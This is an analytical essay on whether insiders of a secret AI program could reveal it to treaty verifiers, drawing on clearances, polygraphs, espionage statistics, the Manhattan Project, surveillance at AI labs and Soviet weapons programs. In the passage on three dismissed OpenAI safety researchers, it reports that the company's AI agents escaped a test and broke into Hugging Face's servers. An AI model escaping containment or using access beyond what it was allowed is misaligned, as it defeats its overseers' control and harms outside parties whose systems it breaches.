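Two of the most famous American leakers roughly fit this description. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Marine officer and Pentagon official, gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. Edward Snowden had enlisted in the Army and held a Top Secret clearance at the CIA and as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). In 2013 he gave journalists documents on the NSA's surveillance programs. Investigators had approved both men for highly classified work, and neither sold the material.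 Americans still disagree about whether either was right to leak it.

Screening therefore changes the mix of potential informants as well as their number. It removes more of the people who would sell secrets or who already favor a foreign government, and fewer of those who would object to something they learn on the job. A clearance system will probably hurt a verifier who relies on paid sources more than one who relies on whistleblowers. What staff believe they are working on also matters to the verifier, because engineers who learn after being cleared that their government is breaking an agreement it signed have a grievance that no investigator could have tested for.

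But loyalty also keeps many objectors quiet. People who take an oath seriously may complain to a superior or resign rather than speak to a foreign inspector.

The American pattern may hold less well in a country that screens for political attitudes. Officials who reject anyone with a record of criticizing the government will remove some future objectors along with the foreign sympathizers, and will teach the rest to hide their opinions. An outsider has no good way to estimate which effect is larger at a Chinese AI company, so it would be unsafe to assume that people who would object on grounds of conscience pass Chinese screening as often as they pass American screening.

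### Polygraphs and the problem of rare spies

Some American agencies also require a polygraph test, in which an examiner asks questions while a machine records breathing, sweating and blood pressure. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, showed why it is hard to find spies with such a test. The committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. The index is the probability that a randomly chosen spy scores as more deceptive than a randomly chosen innocent employee, so 1 is a perfect test and 0.5 is no better than chance.

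The examiner still has to choose a score at which someone fails, and the committee worked out the results for two choices:

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent employees who fail | Innocent employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Lenient, to spare the innocent | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

With the strict threshold, 1,606 people fail and only 8 of them are spies, or about one in 200. With the lenient one, 41 people fail and about one in 20 is a spy, but 8 of the 10 spies keep their jobs.

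Likelihood ratios explain the result. Under the strict threshold, 80% of spies and 16% of innocent employees fail, so a failed test has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the odds that an employee is a spy from 1:999 to about 1:200. Under the lenient threshold, 20% of spies and 0.39% of innocent employees fail, so the ratio is about 51 and the odds rise to about 1:20. Even an employee who fails under the lenient threshold is probably innocent, because so few employees are spies.

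The committee's assumed accuracy was generous. The median was 0.89 in field studies, which tested suspects about specific crimes. The committee thought accuracy was almost certainly lower in general screening, where the examiner does not know whether anything has happened. It concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees, though it accepted that fear of the test could deter some people or make them confess. Ames passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 while working for the Soviet Union, and Ana Montes, a defense intelligence analyst, passed one in 1994 while working for Cuba.

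The manager of a secret AI program would face the same choice. The strict threshold would flag about 160 of every 1,000 innocent researchers, which is hard to accept when rivals are trying to hire them. The lenient threshold would miss most spies. Neither would do much to identify people who will object to the program later, because they have nothing to hide when they are tested.

### Americans who spied

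The best statistics on American spies come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, a Pentagon research group known as PERSEREC. Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008) covers 173 people who began spying between 1947 and 2007. Her later study, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017), extends the period to 2015 and covers 209 people.

In the 2008 study, 63% of the known spies who had begun spying since 1990 held security clearances, so the clearance system had approved most of them. This does not show that screening fails, since cleared people have more secrets to give away and nobody can count the spies whom screening kept out. The other 37% held no clearance, which matters to a verifier because it shows that people whom no investigator has vetted can still learn something a foreign government wants.

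Money had been the leading motive in earlier decades, but people who began spying after 1990 were more likely to act from divided loyalties and to be naturalized citizens with ties abroad. Herbig found that 80% of this later group received no payment and that two thirds volunteered rather than being recruited. These findings strengthen the case for checking foreign ties and weaken the case for treating debt as the main warning sign.

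Known cases are also extremely rare. The 209 people are about three a year over nearly seven decades. About 4 million Americans were eligible for access to classified information in 2019. If that number had held throughout and every spy had been cleared, the rate would be less than one known spy per million cleared people per year. At that rate, a program with 10,000 cleared staff would have one known spy about every 130 years on average.

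A verifier should not treat this figure as the rate at which insiders talk, because PERSEREC could count only identified spies. A foreign service that runs a source well will keep that source out of the statistics. Most spies in the database also had no special reason to believe their work violated an international agreement.

### The Manhattan Project as a test of screening

The Manhattan Project is the most informative historical test because researchers have since read some Soviet files. At its peak it employed nearly 129,000 people. The FBI checked each of them for a criminal history and links to rival governments, according to AI Frontiers, although the depth of wartime checks varied with the job.

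The Manhattan Project needed scientists too badly to reject everyone whose loyalty was in doubt. Security officers objected to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director at Los Alamos, because of his links to communists. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, ordered them in July 1943 to clear Oppenheimer anyway because he was essential. Groves also distrusted the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard and wanted the government to intern him, but Szilard stayed on the project. Many of the best physicists were refugees whose pasts American investigators could not easily check, and quite a few scientists sympathized with the Soviet Union, then an American ally.

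Several spies got through:

- *Klaus Fuchs* was a German physicist who had fled the Nazis because he was a communist activist. He arrived with the British scientific team, and the Americans relied on British assurances about him. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union information on the plutonium bomb and on separating uranium isotopes.
- *Ted Hall* joined Los Alamos at 18, straight from Harvard, where he had been a communist and a labor organizer. At 19 he approached a Soviet representative in New York and offered to help, partly because he thought an American monopoly on the bomb would be dangerous.
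- *David Greenglass* was an Army machinist and a communist. He passed on information about the bomb's triggering mechanism, and family members helped him do it.

Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass each had a political record that a stricter screen could have found. A rule against foreigners would have stopped Fuchs but not Hall or Greenglass, who were born in New York.

Soviet files and decrypted cables later showed that these spies had given Moscow about 10,000 pages of technical material, including the plutonium bomb design from two separate sources. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a copy of that design. David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies. Insiders supplied the details of the American project, though Moscow had other clues that it existed, including a Soviet physicist's observation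 that American papers on fission had stopped appearing.

American counterintelligence was slow to identify the Soviet sources at Los Alamos. Fuchs came under suspicion only in 1949, after codebreakers read Soviet cables. Hall denied everything, and prosecutors never charged him because they would have had to reveal the decrypted cables. Historians did not publicly identify Oscar Seborer, another of the sources, until 2019.

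At least six employees of the Manhattan Project or its contractors spied for the Soviet Union: these four, plus George Koval and Russell McNutt. Spread over about three and a half years and 129,000 workers, that is around 13 per million workers per year, more than 15 times the rate implied by PERSEREC's figures. Ideology explains part of the difference, since few governments today attract scientists as the Soviet Union did. But part of it may come from better evidence about the Manhattan Project, and the later rate might look higher if more foreign intelligence archives were open.

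Poor priorities also contributed. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, argues in *Restricted Data* (2021) that Groves worried a great deal about Congress and the public discovering the project. After the war, Groves told Congress that security staff had concentrated more on leaks and indiscretions than on disloyalty. The FBI and Army intelligence also split responsibility for catching spies, and they distrusted each other.

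There were still many leaks. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* quotes the project's declassified official history, which records more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorized people and about 100 suspected cases of espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental, and staff who broke the rules usually received a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act. In 1943 investigators even looked into Protestant ministers in the South who had preached about the energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

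Manhattan Project investigators handled about 15 leaks for every suspected case of espionage. Background checks do little to prevent careless talk, because honest people talk too. Screening may therefore hinder a verifier who collects careless remarks less than one who waits for a deliberate informant. Such remarks are hard to interpret, though, and there is no sign that Germany or Japan pieced the project together from them.

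The project also had objectors, who behaved differently from the spies. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why, and did not publish his account until 1985. In July 1945, Szilard and 69 other scientists signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender. They sent the petition through official channels, and it never reached him. All these objectors had passed whatever screening the project applied, and none is known to have revealed the secret to stop the bombing.

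According to the official history, staff kept quiet mainly out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers. These motives were strong in a war against Nazi Germany but may be weaker in a peacetime AI program whose staff think their government is cheating on an agreement.

The Soviet Union received thousands of pages because some insiders trusted it, while the American public and most of Congress heard nothing until August 1945. For a verifier, this is the most awkward part of the history, because an inspectorate that insiders had never heard of, or regarded as a tool of a hostile state, might have received nothing while the program leaked steadily to someone else.

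### Vetting AI staff in the United States in 2026

American companies do not need cleared staff to build commercial AI models, and they set most of their own hiring checks, which some have tightened. OpenAI increased staff vetting after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to people close to the company cited in OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*.

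The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. A partnership may take several forms, including help with personnel vetting. The memorandum doesn't require companies to take part or researchers to hold clearances. If an American lab has government help with vetting, an observer can therefore conclude that the lab joined a voluntary security scheme open to ordinary commercial developers.

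Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report by The Information that administration officials had suggested barring foreign employees at American labs from the most capable AI models. Industry objections kept the idea out of President Trump's June 2 executive order.

A version of it took effect by other means ten days later, on June 12, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including, as Fortune (2026) noted, Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic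 models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). On June 26 he exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported, and on June 30 the department lifted the controls altogether. The department could still impose the same condition on another model.

Supporters of barring foreign staff argue that a foreign government can threaten a researcher's family or appeal to national loyalty, and PERSEREC's figures since 1990 do show more spies with foreign ties. An arrest in October 2026 gave the argument new force, though it is weak evidence about foreign staff in general. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) report in the Washington Post article *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* that federal agents detained a Saudi employee of OpenAI on suspicion of planting a recording device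 at its headquarters. The employee had studied at MIT, held a green card and lived in the United States for more than a decade. The charges did not include foreign espionage, and the government had not said whether the employee was acting for anyone else, according to the Post's reporting in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

The main argument against a bar is that it would exclude many people. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023. Some of them have naturalized and could apply for a clearance, and some are Americans who studied abroad, so the share who are foreign citizens is lower. Just Security puts the share from China at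 38% of researchers at leading conferences, and AI Frontiers puts it at nearly half of the top tier. Both figures come from the think tank MacroPolo and count people by where they took their first degree, so neither measures citizenship.

Even with those corrections, a bar on foreigners would remove a large part of the workforce at the leading labs. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* argued that applying the June order to every lab would make frontier models unprofitable to develop and possibly illegal. Some of the excluded researchers would presumably go to work for competitors, as the Chinese-born rocket scientist Qian Xuesen did. The United States withdrew his clearance in 1950 over unproven allegations and deported him in 1955, and he went on to lead China's missile program.

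A Just Security article recommends basing the depth of each employee's background check on what they can access. Most staff would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared against government watchlists. Those who use unreleased models or test them for weapons-related knowledge would be asked about travel to countries of concern and continuing contacts there. The few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards would go through something close to a full security clearance, with continuous vetting.

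State law makes it harder for AI companies to screen job candidates for foreign agents. Most leading labs have their headquarters in California, where an employer who buys an investigative report on a candidate must disclose what the inquiry covers, obtain consent and let the candidate request a copy. This could reveal the company's findings to a suspected agent. If the government did the counterintelligence work, it could keep the sensitive details and give the company only a recommendation. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, go further and argue that the federal government should treat the labs' security, now a private business decision, as its own responsibility.

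In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND, a research organization that often works for the US government, sets out five levels of protection for the techniques and know-how behind AI progress (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 5 might stop the most capable states. Background screening of new staff in sensitive roles begins at level 3. Only level 5 restricts a lab's most sensitive techniques to people cleared by a single country and rules out routinely sharing them with foreign staff.

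Technical know-how is harder to guard than model weights because an employee can carry it out in their head. The experts whom RAND consulted named human intelligence as their greatest concern. They agreed that the highest levels of protection would badly disrupt research, but disagreed on whether that protection was worth it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that an operative planted by a foreign state is difficult to detect, and call clearances a more direct but still imperfect defense. They rely heavily on compartmentalization, dividing the work so that no employee knows all of it.

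Compartmentalization hinders a thief more than a verifier, because someone trying to copy a training method needs most of its parts, while a verifier may need only one engineer who knows that an undeclared training run took place. Compartmentalization still reduces what verifiers can learn from informants, since an engineer who sees only one part of the work may never realize that the work breaks an agreement.

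Cleared research teams also take a long time to assemble. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that might need level 5 to begin years ahead. An American government that wanted a secret AI program quickly would have to choose between a small team of people who already hold clearances and a stronger team assembled by making exceptions, as Groves did. China trains so many AI researchers at home that it would lose much less by excluding foreigners. A verifier should therefore expect a hurried American program to contain more people whose security files raise doubts, and more who might take their knowledge to another country, than a Chinese program of the same size.

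## Judging what surveillance of staff deters

Screening can do little about an engineer who turns against the program after joining, so managers also rely on surveillance. Surveillance changes what the engineer expects to happen after acting on their opinions, but not the opinions themselves.

### How monitoring changes an insider's choice

A simple inequality describes the choice. An insider reports the program if

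value of reporting > probability of identification × cost of punishment

An insider may gain money, revenge or a clear conscience by defecting. Suppose, with invented figures, that monitoring raises the probability of identification from 5% to 50% while the punishment stays the same. The gain must then be ten times as large to outweigh the expected punishment. In practice, insiders have to guess the probability, mostly from what happened to colleagues, so one well-known arrest can deter people whom the monitoring would never have caught.

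Much of the increase comes from records that let investigators narrow the list of suspects afterwards, even if nobody was watching at the time. In 2017 the news site The Intercept obtained a secret NSA report on Russian hacking. According to the FBI, six people had printed the report, and one of them, a contractor called Reality Winner, had emailed the site from a work computer, apparently about a podcast. Agents arrested Winner two days before the article appeared.

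Compartmentalization makes reporting riskier because each secret has fewer possible sources. Passing on a fact that 400 people know is much safer than passing on one that six people know. If few people know a precise detail, a verifier who repeats it in public may give the source away. A vaguer statement protects the source better but persuades fewer people.

Monitoring also affects what colleagues tell each other. Someone with doubts about a program would normally discuss them with a friend at work. If both think the company reads their messages or expects them to report odd remarks, neither will raise the subject, and each may conclude that nobody else objects.

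Colleagues do not reliably report suspicious behavior. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents in an online chat group for about a year before his arrest in April 2023. The Air Force's inspector general found that several people in his unit had noticed him looking at intelligence he did not need and had failed to report everything they knew. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

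### Tighter access at American AI companies

The public knows far more about surveillance at American AI companies than at Chinese ones, because former staff, journalists and prosecutors have described it. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had been tightening its security since the previous summer, and sped up this work after DeepSeek released R1. Under a policy known as "tenting," only staff admitted to a sensitive project could know its details, and they had to check that a colleague had also been admitted before discussing it in a shared office. Staff had to scan a fingerprint to enter some rooms.

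By November 2026 the separation of staff had become partly physical. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays another Financial Times article, which described "tented spaces" and turnstiles in OpenAI's offices and separate areas for public and private meetings. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

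Yet other evidence suggests that access at OpenAI had stayed fairly open. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, cites five people familiar with the company's practices. They said that staff had warned top executives and the board about weak security since before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could also see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. AI agents have made such openness riskier because they can search through more code than a human thief could manage.

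OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, and that its main store does not contain model weights. The two accounts can both be true, since a company may restrict access to its next big model and leave older or less obvious work open to most engineers. Reuters' sources also described a change of direction in 2026. One said that a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August.

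This history affects whom a verifier should want to talk to. Someone who left OpenAI during the open years may know about many projects, but that knowledge is becoming outdated. Someone who joined after the controls tightened has more recent knowledge of fewer projects and is easier to identify as the source if they share it.

The companies have also hired people who used to catch or recruit spies. Constantin reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and that in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its staff. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned that people had applied for jobs under false identities, and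 that states or competitors might pressure employees after they joined.

Former intelligence officers know how a foreign service approaches a source, so hiring them should hinder recruited sources in particular. Their effect on whistleblowers depends on what the company tells them to look for, because an officer who can find an engineer paid by a foreign government can also find one who has been talking to a safety evaluator.

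### A recording device in a conference room

The October 2026 arrest at OpenAI, which revived the argument for barring foreign staff, is also a rare example of surveillance catching someone. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the criminal complaint. On about September 30, OpenAI staff found a recorder behind the television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, and the company determined that someone had put it there two days earlier. On October 9, federal agents arrested an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. The engineer was not authorized to use the room, where executives often discussed unpublished research and dealings with the government.

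The OpenAI conference room had no camera when the recorder was planted. Cameras elsewhere in the building had filmed the engineer near the room about six times in September, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report. The complaint also cites the engineer's searches on an internal tool for meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to study the device and work out who had planted it. It then installed a camera in the room, which filmed the engineer coming back to look behind the television.

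No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, the monitoring helped identify a suspect within days but had not deterred the engineer. Apparently nobody questioned six visits to a forbidden area until someone found the recorder and reviewed the footage. Nobody can know how many devices remain undiscovered, so the case provides little evidence of how often such monitoring succeeds.

Later filings suggest why deterrence might have failed. Prosecutors allege that the engineer was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit the engineer for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia, AsiaOne reports. They also claim that the engineer was preparing to leave the United States, and that a Saudi military official had bought the plane tickets on which the engineer's wife and infant son left in October, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*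 (2026). In the inequality, a job and protection waiting abroad greatly reduce the punishment an insider can expect, even when the chance of identification is high. The same cameras would therefore do more to deter a whistleblower who wants to keep living in the same city and working in the same field, since that person has no such escape.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

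OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI has not published the details of any violation.

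The researchers reject this account. Korbak said he was told, without examples or anything in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang said the reason given was that she had opened an executive's email. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three explain that the executive had given Wang access for recruiting, and that she had asked for it to be removed but the IT department failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, they write, she told the executive within minutes. They also deny giving The Information the material for an article about how hard OpenAI's newest models were to monitor.

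No outsider can tell from these statements which side is right. What the remaining staff believe matters more for judging deterrence. The letter describes former colleagues as "afraid to speak" and argues that if conduct that was normal a month earlier can now end a career, everyone is "left guessing where the line is." Wang wrote more bluntly on social media that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next, Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

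People who have just lost their jobs have an interest in saying this, and they don't say how many colleagues have gone quiet. Some evidence points the other way. Reuters published its account of OpenAI's security problems a month after the dismissals, so people with knowledge of the company were still willing to talk to journalists. But Reuters did not name its five sources or say how many still worked at OpenAI, and former employees are harder to punish.

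A better test would compare what staff do openly before and after the dismissals. In July 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on slowing the development of the most advanced AI, according to Korbak and colleagues. If a similar petition now drew only 50 signatures from OpenAI employees, that would make the claim that the dismissals had frightened people much stronger, provided that nothing else had changed their minds about slowing down.

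The argument about guessing the line has force even if OpenAI's account is correct. When employees don't know exactly which disclosures are punishable, careful ones stay well away from the limit, and they first stop having conversations that the company would have allowed.

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had sent the board a memo warning that the company's defenses against Chinese espionage were too weak. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts Aschenbrenner's claims that the memo led to an official warning from human resources, and that interviewers later asked about the safety team's loyalty to the company. OpenAI told the New York Times that his concerns had not led to the dismissal. Its stated reason was that he had leaked information. Aschenbrenner described the leak as sharing a planning document with three outside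 researchers for comment.

### Whether monitored employees break fewer rules

Experiments on ordinary workers have produced conflicting results. Chase Thiel and colleagues, in *Stripped of Agency* (2023), first surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that those under surveillance were more likely to ignore instructions, steal office equipment or deliberately work slowly. That could mean that employers watch their worst staff most closely, so the researchers gave about 200 other employees a set of tasks, told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those who were told they were being watched cheated more than the others.

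The researchers think surveillance makes people feel less responsible for their own conduct, as if behaving well were now the watcher's job. The effect was weaker among employees who thought their employer treated them fairly.

Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee found nearly the opposite in *Cleaning House* (2015). They studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag transactions in which a waiter was probably stealing. The restaurants adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those still waiting. Thefts the software could identify fell by about 22%, and sales rose by about 7%. Most of the change came from the same waiters behaving differently, and little from managers replacing them.

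The restaurant study is better evidence about deterrence, because the waiters were stealing real money and could lose their jobs, while participants who cheated in Thiel's experiment risked almost nothing. Thiel's participants were also told only that someone was watching them, whereas the restaurant software looked for one offense and could link it to one person. Monitoring may need to be targeted to deter people rather than mostly annoy them.

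The average effect in either direction seems small. In a 2022 review, Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar combined 70 samples of workers and found a correlation of 0.09 between electronic monitoring and harmful behavior at work. Less than 1% of the variation in behavior (0.09 squared) is associated with monitoring. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.11.

The average effect of surveillance can hide large differences between people. In a field experiment that Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer, Seth Sanders and Lowell Taylor published in 2002, a telephone fundraising company varied how often it appeared to catch callers who claimed donations they had not won. Many callers cheated more when they thought the company was checking less. Many others behaved the same regardless, and which group a caller fell into was related to how well they thought the company treated them.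 An AI program will probably contain both types of people, and surveillance deters only the first.

None of these researchers studied people deciding whether to reveal a secret, and restaurant theft is a poor model for an act of conscience. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined a closer case, the effect of surveillance on a legal activity. After Snowden's leaks made NSA surveillance front-page news in June 2013, views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by 20% to 30%, depending on the method of comparison, although hardly any of the readers risked punishment. Surveillance may well deter an engineer from a lawful conversation with an inspector in the same way.

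### Fear against resentment

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, is the extreme case. By the usual estimate, it had about 189,000 unofficial informers in 1989, more than 1% of the population. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch used Stasi records in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021) to measure how surveillance affects trust. Some Stasi district offices recruited informers more eagerly than others, so neighboring counties on opposite sides of a district border could have similar populations but very different numbers of informers. After reunification, people from the more heavily watched counties trusted strangers and institutions less. They also earned less and were more often unemployed.

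People who distrust their own government have more reason to report it, but people in those counties had also learned to distrust strangers and institutions, and a treaty inspector is a stranger from an institution. This distrust outlasted the Stasi, so an engineer who has moved abroad after years of being watched may still be reluctant to talk, even after the surveillance has ended.

A rough calculation shows how much resentment surveillance would have to cause to outweigh the fear it creates. Suppose 20 of a program's 1,000 insiders would like to report it, and without surveillance one in four of them would dare. The verifier then hears from five people. If surveillance cuts the share who dare to one in 20, the number who would like to report has to rise from 20 to 100 for the verifier to still hear from five. These numbers are invented, but given the small effects of surveillance in ordinary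 workplaces, such a fivefold increase seems unlikely. Heavy surveillance therefore probably leaves a verifier with fewer informants.

Resentment still matters because one informant may be enough. Foreign intelligence officers look for people with a grievance, and a humiliating search or an unexplained dismissal can create one. People who leave take their resentment with them but escape most of the monitoring. Surveillance should therefore increase the share of informants who are former employees. This fits the OpenAI cases, in which the three researchers published their letter only after they had lost their jobs. A verifier facing a heavily monitored program should put more effort into finding people who have left it.

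### Separating theft from conscientious reporting

Surveillance catches both thieves and whistleblowers because it records what people do, and the two often act in the same ways. Both may open documents outside their normal work, contact someone outside the company and try to hide what they are doing. A whistleblower is often easier to catch than a professional spy, having no training in avoiding attention and no foreign service to help. A company that makes its monitoring stricter may therefore stop whistleblowers sooner than spies.

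But a thief needs far more material than an engineer who only wants to show that a secret training run took place. A company that wanted to stop the thief and spare the engineer could use that difference in several ways:

- *Concentrate on the valuable material.* Close monitoring of access to weights and core code would catch most serious theft. Monitoring whom employees talk to adds less protection against theft and does more to discourage reporting.
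- *Write down the rules on outside contacts.* Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations. A written rule would also help the company, since it could then show that someone had broken it.
- *Restrict who can search the records.* If managers can look through the logs for whoever complained about them, any monitoring system will deter complaints. A separate office could require a specific suspicion of theft before allowing a search.
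- *Give reasons for dismissals.* An independent reviewer could check the evidence whenever a company wants to dismiss someone who has recently raised a concern, and the employee could receive the reasons in writing.
- *Protect disclosure as a last resort.* In 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed," as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. A company can promise this in its contracts, whatever whistleblower law requires.

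Companies reasonably object that a spy can pose as a whistleblower. Someone who wants to pass on a training method could put it in a safety report, and a rule protecting that report would also protect the theft. Sending such reports only to a named body with its own duty of confidentiality would reduce the risk, because the technical details would not reach a competitor unless the body had a spy of its own.

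Written rules are the cheapest of these measures, and publishing them reveals no secrets. OpenAI has said it agrees with the three researchers' recommendations, so outsiders can check whether it publishes such rules.

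## Judging what travel restrictions close off: Soviet and Israeli weapons programs

Insiders are harder to watch once they are abroad, so governments with secrets to protect have often restricted their travel as well. The Soviet Union seldom let its biological weapons scientists leave the country, while technicians in Israel's nuclear weapons program could go backpacking in Europe. Each program had run for at least fifteen years before an insider described it in detail, and both insiders did so in England.

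### What an informant gains by going abroad

Most simply, a foreign trip lets an insider talk where nobody from home is listening. An insider could send a message without leaving, but a short message rarely convinces anyone. Investigators want to ask questions, check the answers with specialists and ask more, which can take weeks or months. The insider also needs protection from arrest, which a foreign government can offer reliably only on territory it controls. If the insider's family is still at home, the authorities there can punish the family instead.

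| Restriction | Safe place to talk | Time for questioning | Protection afterwards | Family out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval for travel | Lost to anyone refused | Short, if the traveler has to return on schedule | Lost to anyone refused | Lost if relatives need approval too |
| Passport custody | Lost until the employer releases the passport | Lost until then | Lost until then | Not affected |
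| Relatives kept at home | Not affected | Short, if the insider goes back to them | Not affected for the insider | Lost |
| Waiting period after leaving a post | Delayed | Delayed | Delayed | Delayed if relatives stay too |

Prior approval and passport custody can stop someone from leaving, but they can't bring back a traveler who decides to stay abroad. A government that lets some insiders travel therefore has a reason to keep their relatives at home, as Chinese officials reportedly now do with some AI executives. Under prior approval, an official whose career could end if a traveler fails to return is also safer refusing any doubtful request.

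Waiting periods, which are meant to let knowledge go out of date before outsiders hear it, don't always work. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium while he was a prisoner in the Soviet Union. The Soviet authorities moved him to less sensitive work for about two years before releasing him in 1956. American intelligence officers then questioned him, and he later rebuilt the centrifuge at the University of Virginia because Western engineers still had nothing as good.

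In an AI program, training methods may be out of date after a year, but the location of an undeclared data center is worth knowing as long as the building is in use.

### Biopreparat before 1989

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. In April 1974 it created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian agency for medicines and vaccines that became the center of a secret weapons program. Biopreparat came to employ 30,000 to 40,000 people at 40 to 50 sites, and the military also ran its own laboratories.

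Much of what outsiders know about Biopreparat comes from Ken Alibek, its first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) reports that no scientist or technician defected from the agency in its first fifteen years. Military staff carried papers that identified them as ordinary scientists. At the annual review of one institute, guards collected everyone's notes, and the scientists needed special permission to see them again. Alibek's relatives did not know what he did, and his sister suspected he was working on a secret project to clone people.

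Western governments did have clues. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory, and a Russian émigré magazine in West Germany soon reported the outbreak. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, wrote in a 1985 memoir that the defense minister had told the armed forces to keep their biological weapons program despite the treaty. But Shevchenko had never worked in a weapons laboratory and could not describe what was inside one.

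### Pasechnik's trip to Paris

Vladimir Pasechnik directed the Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad. CISSM (2013), a research center at the University of Maryland, counts it among Biopreparat's four major research institutes. In the spring of 1989 he told Alibek that a French maker of pharmaceutical equipment had invited him to Paris. Alibek had the authority to approve such trips and did so on the spot, remarking that Pasechnik had been working hard. Some months later Pasechnik phoned to check that he still had permission. Alibek, who was busy, had assumed the trip was over.

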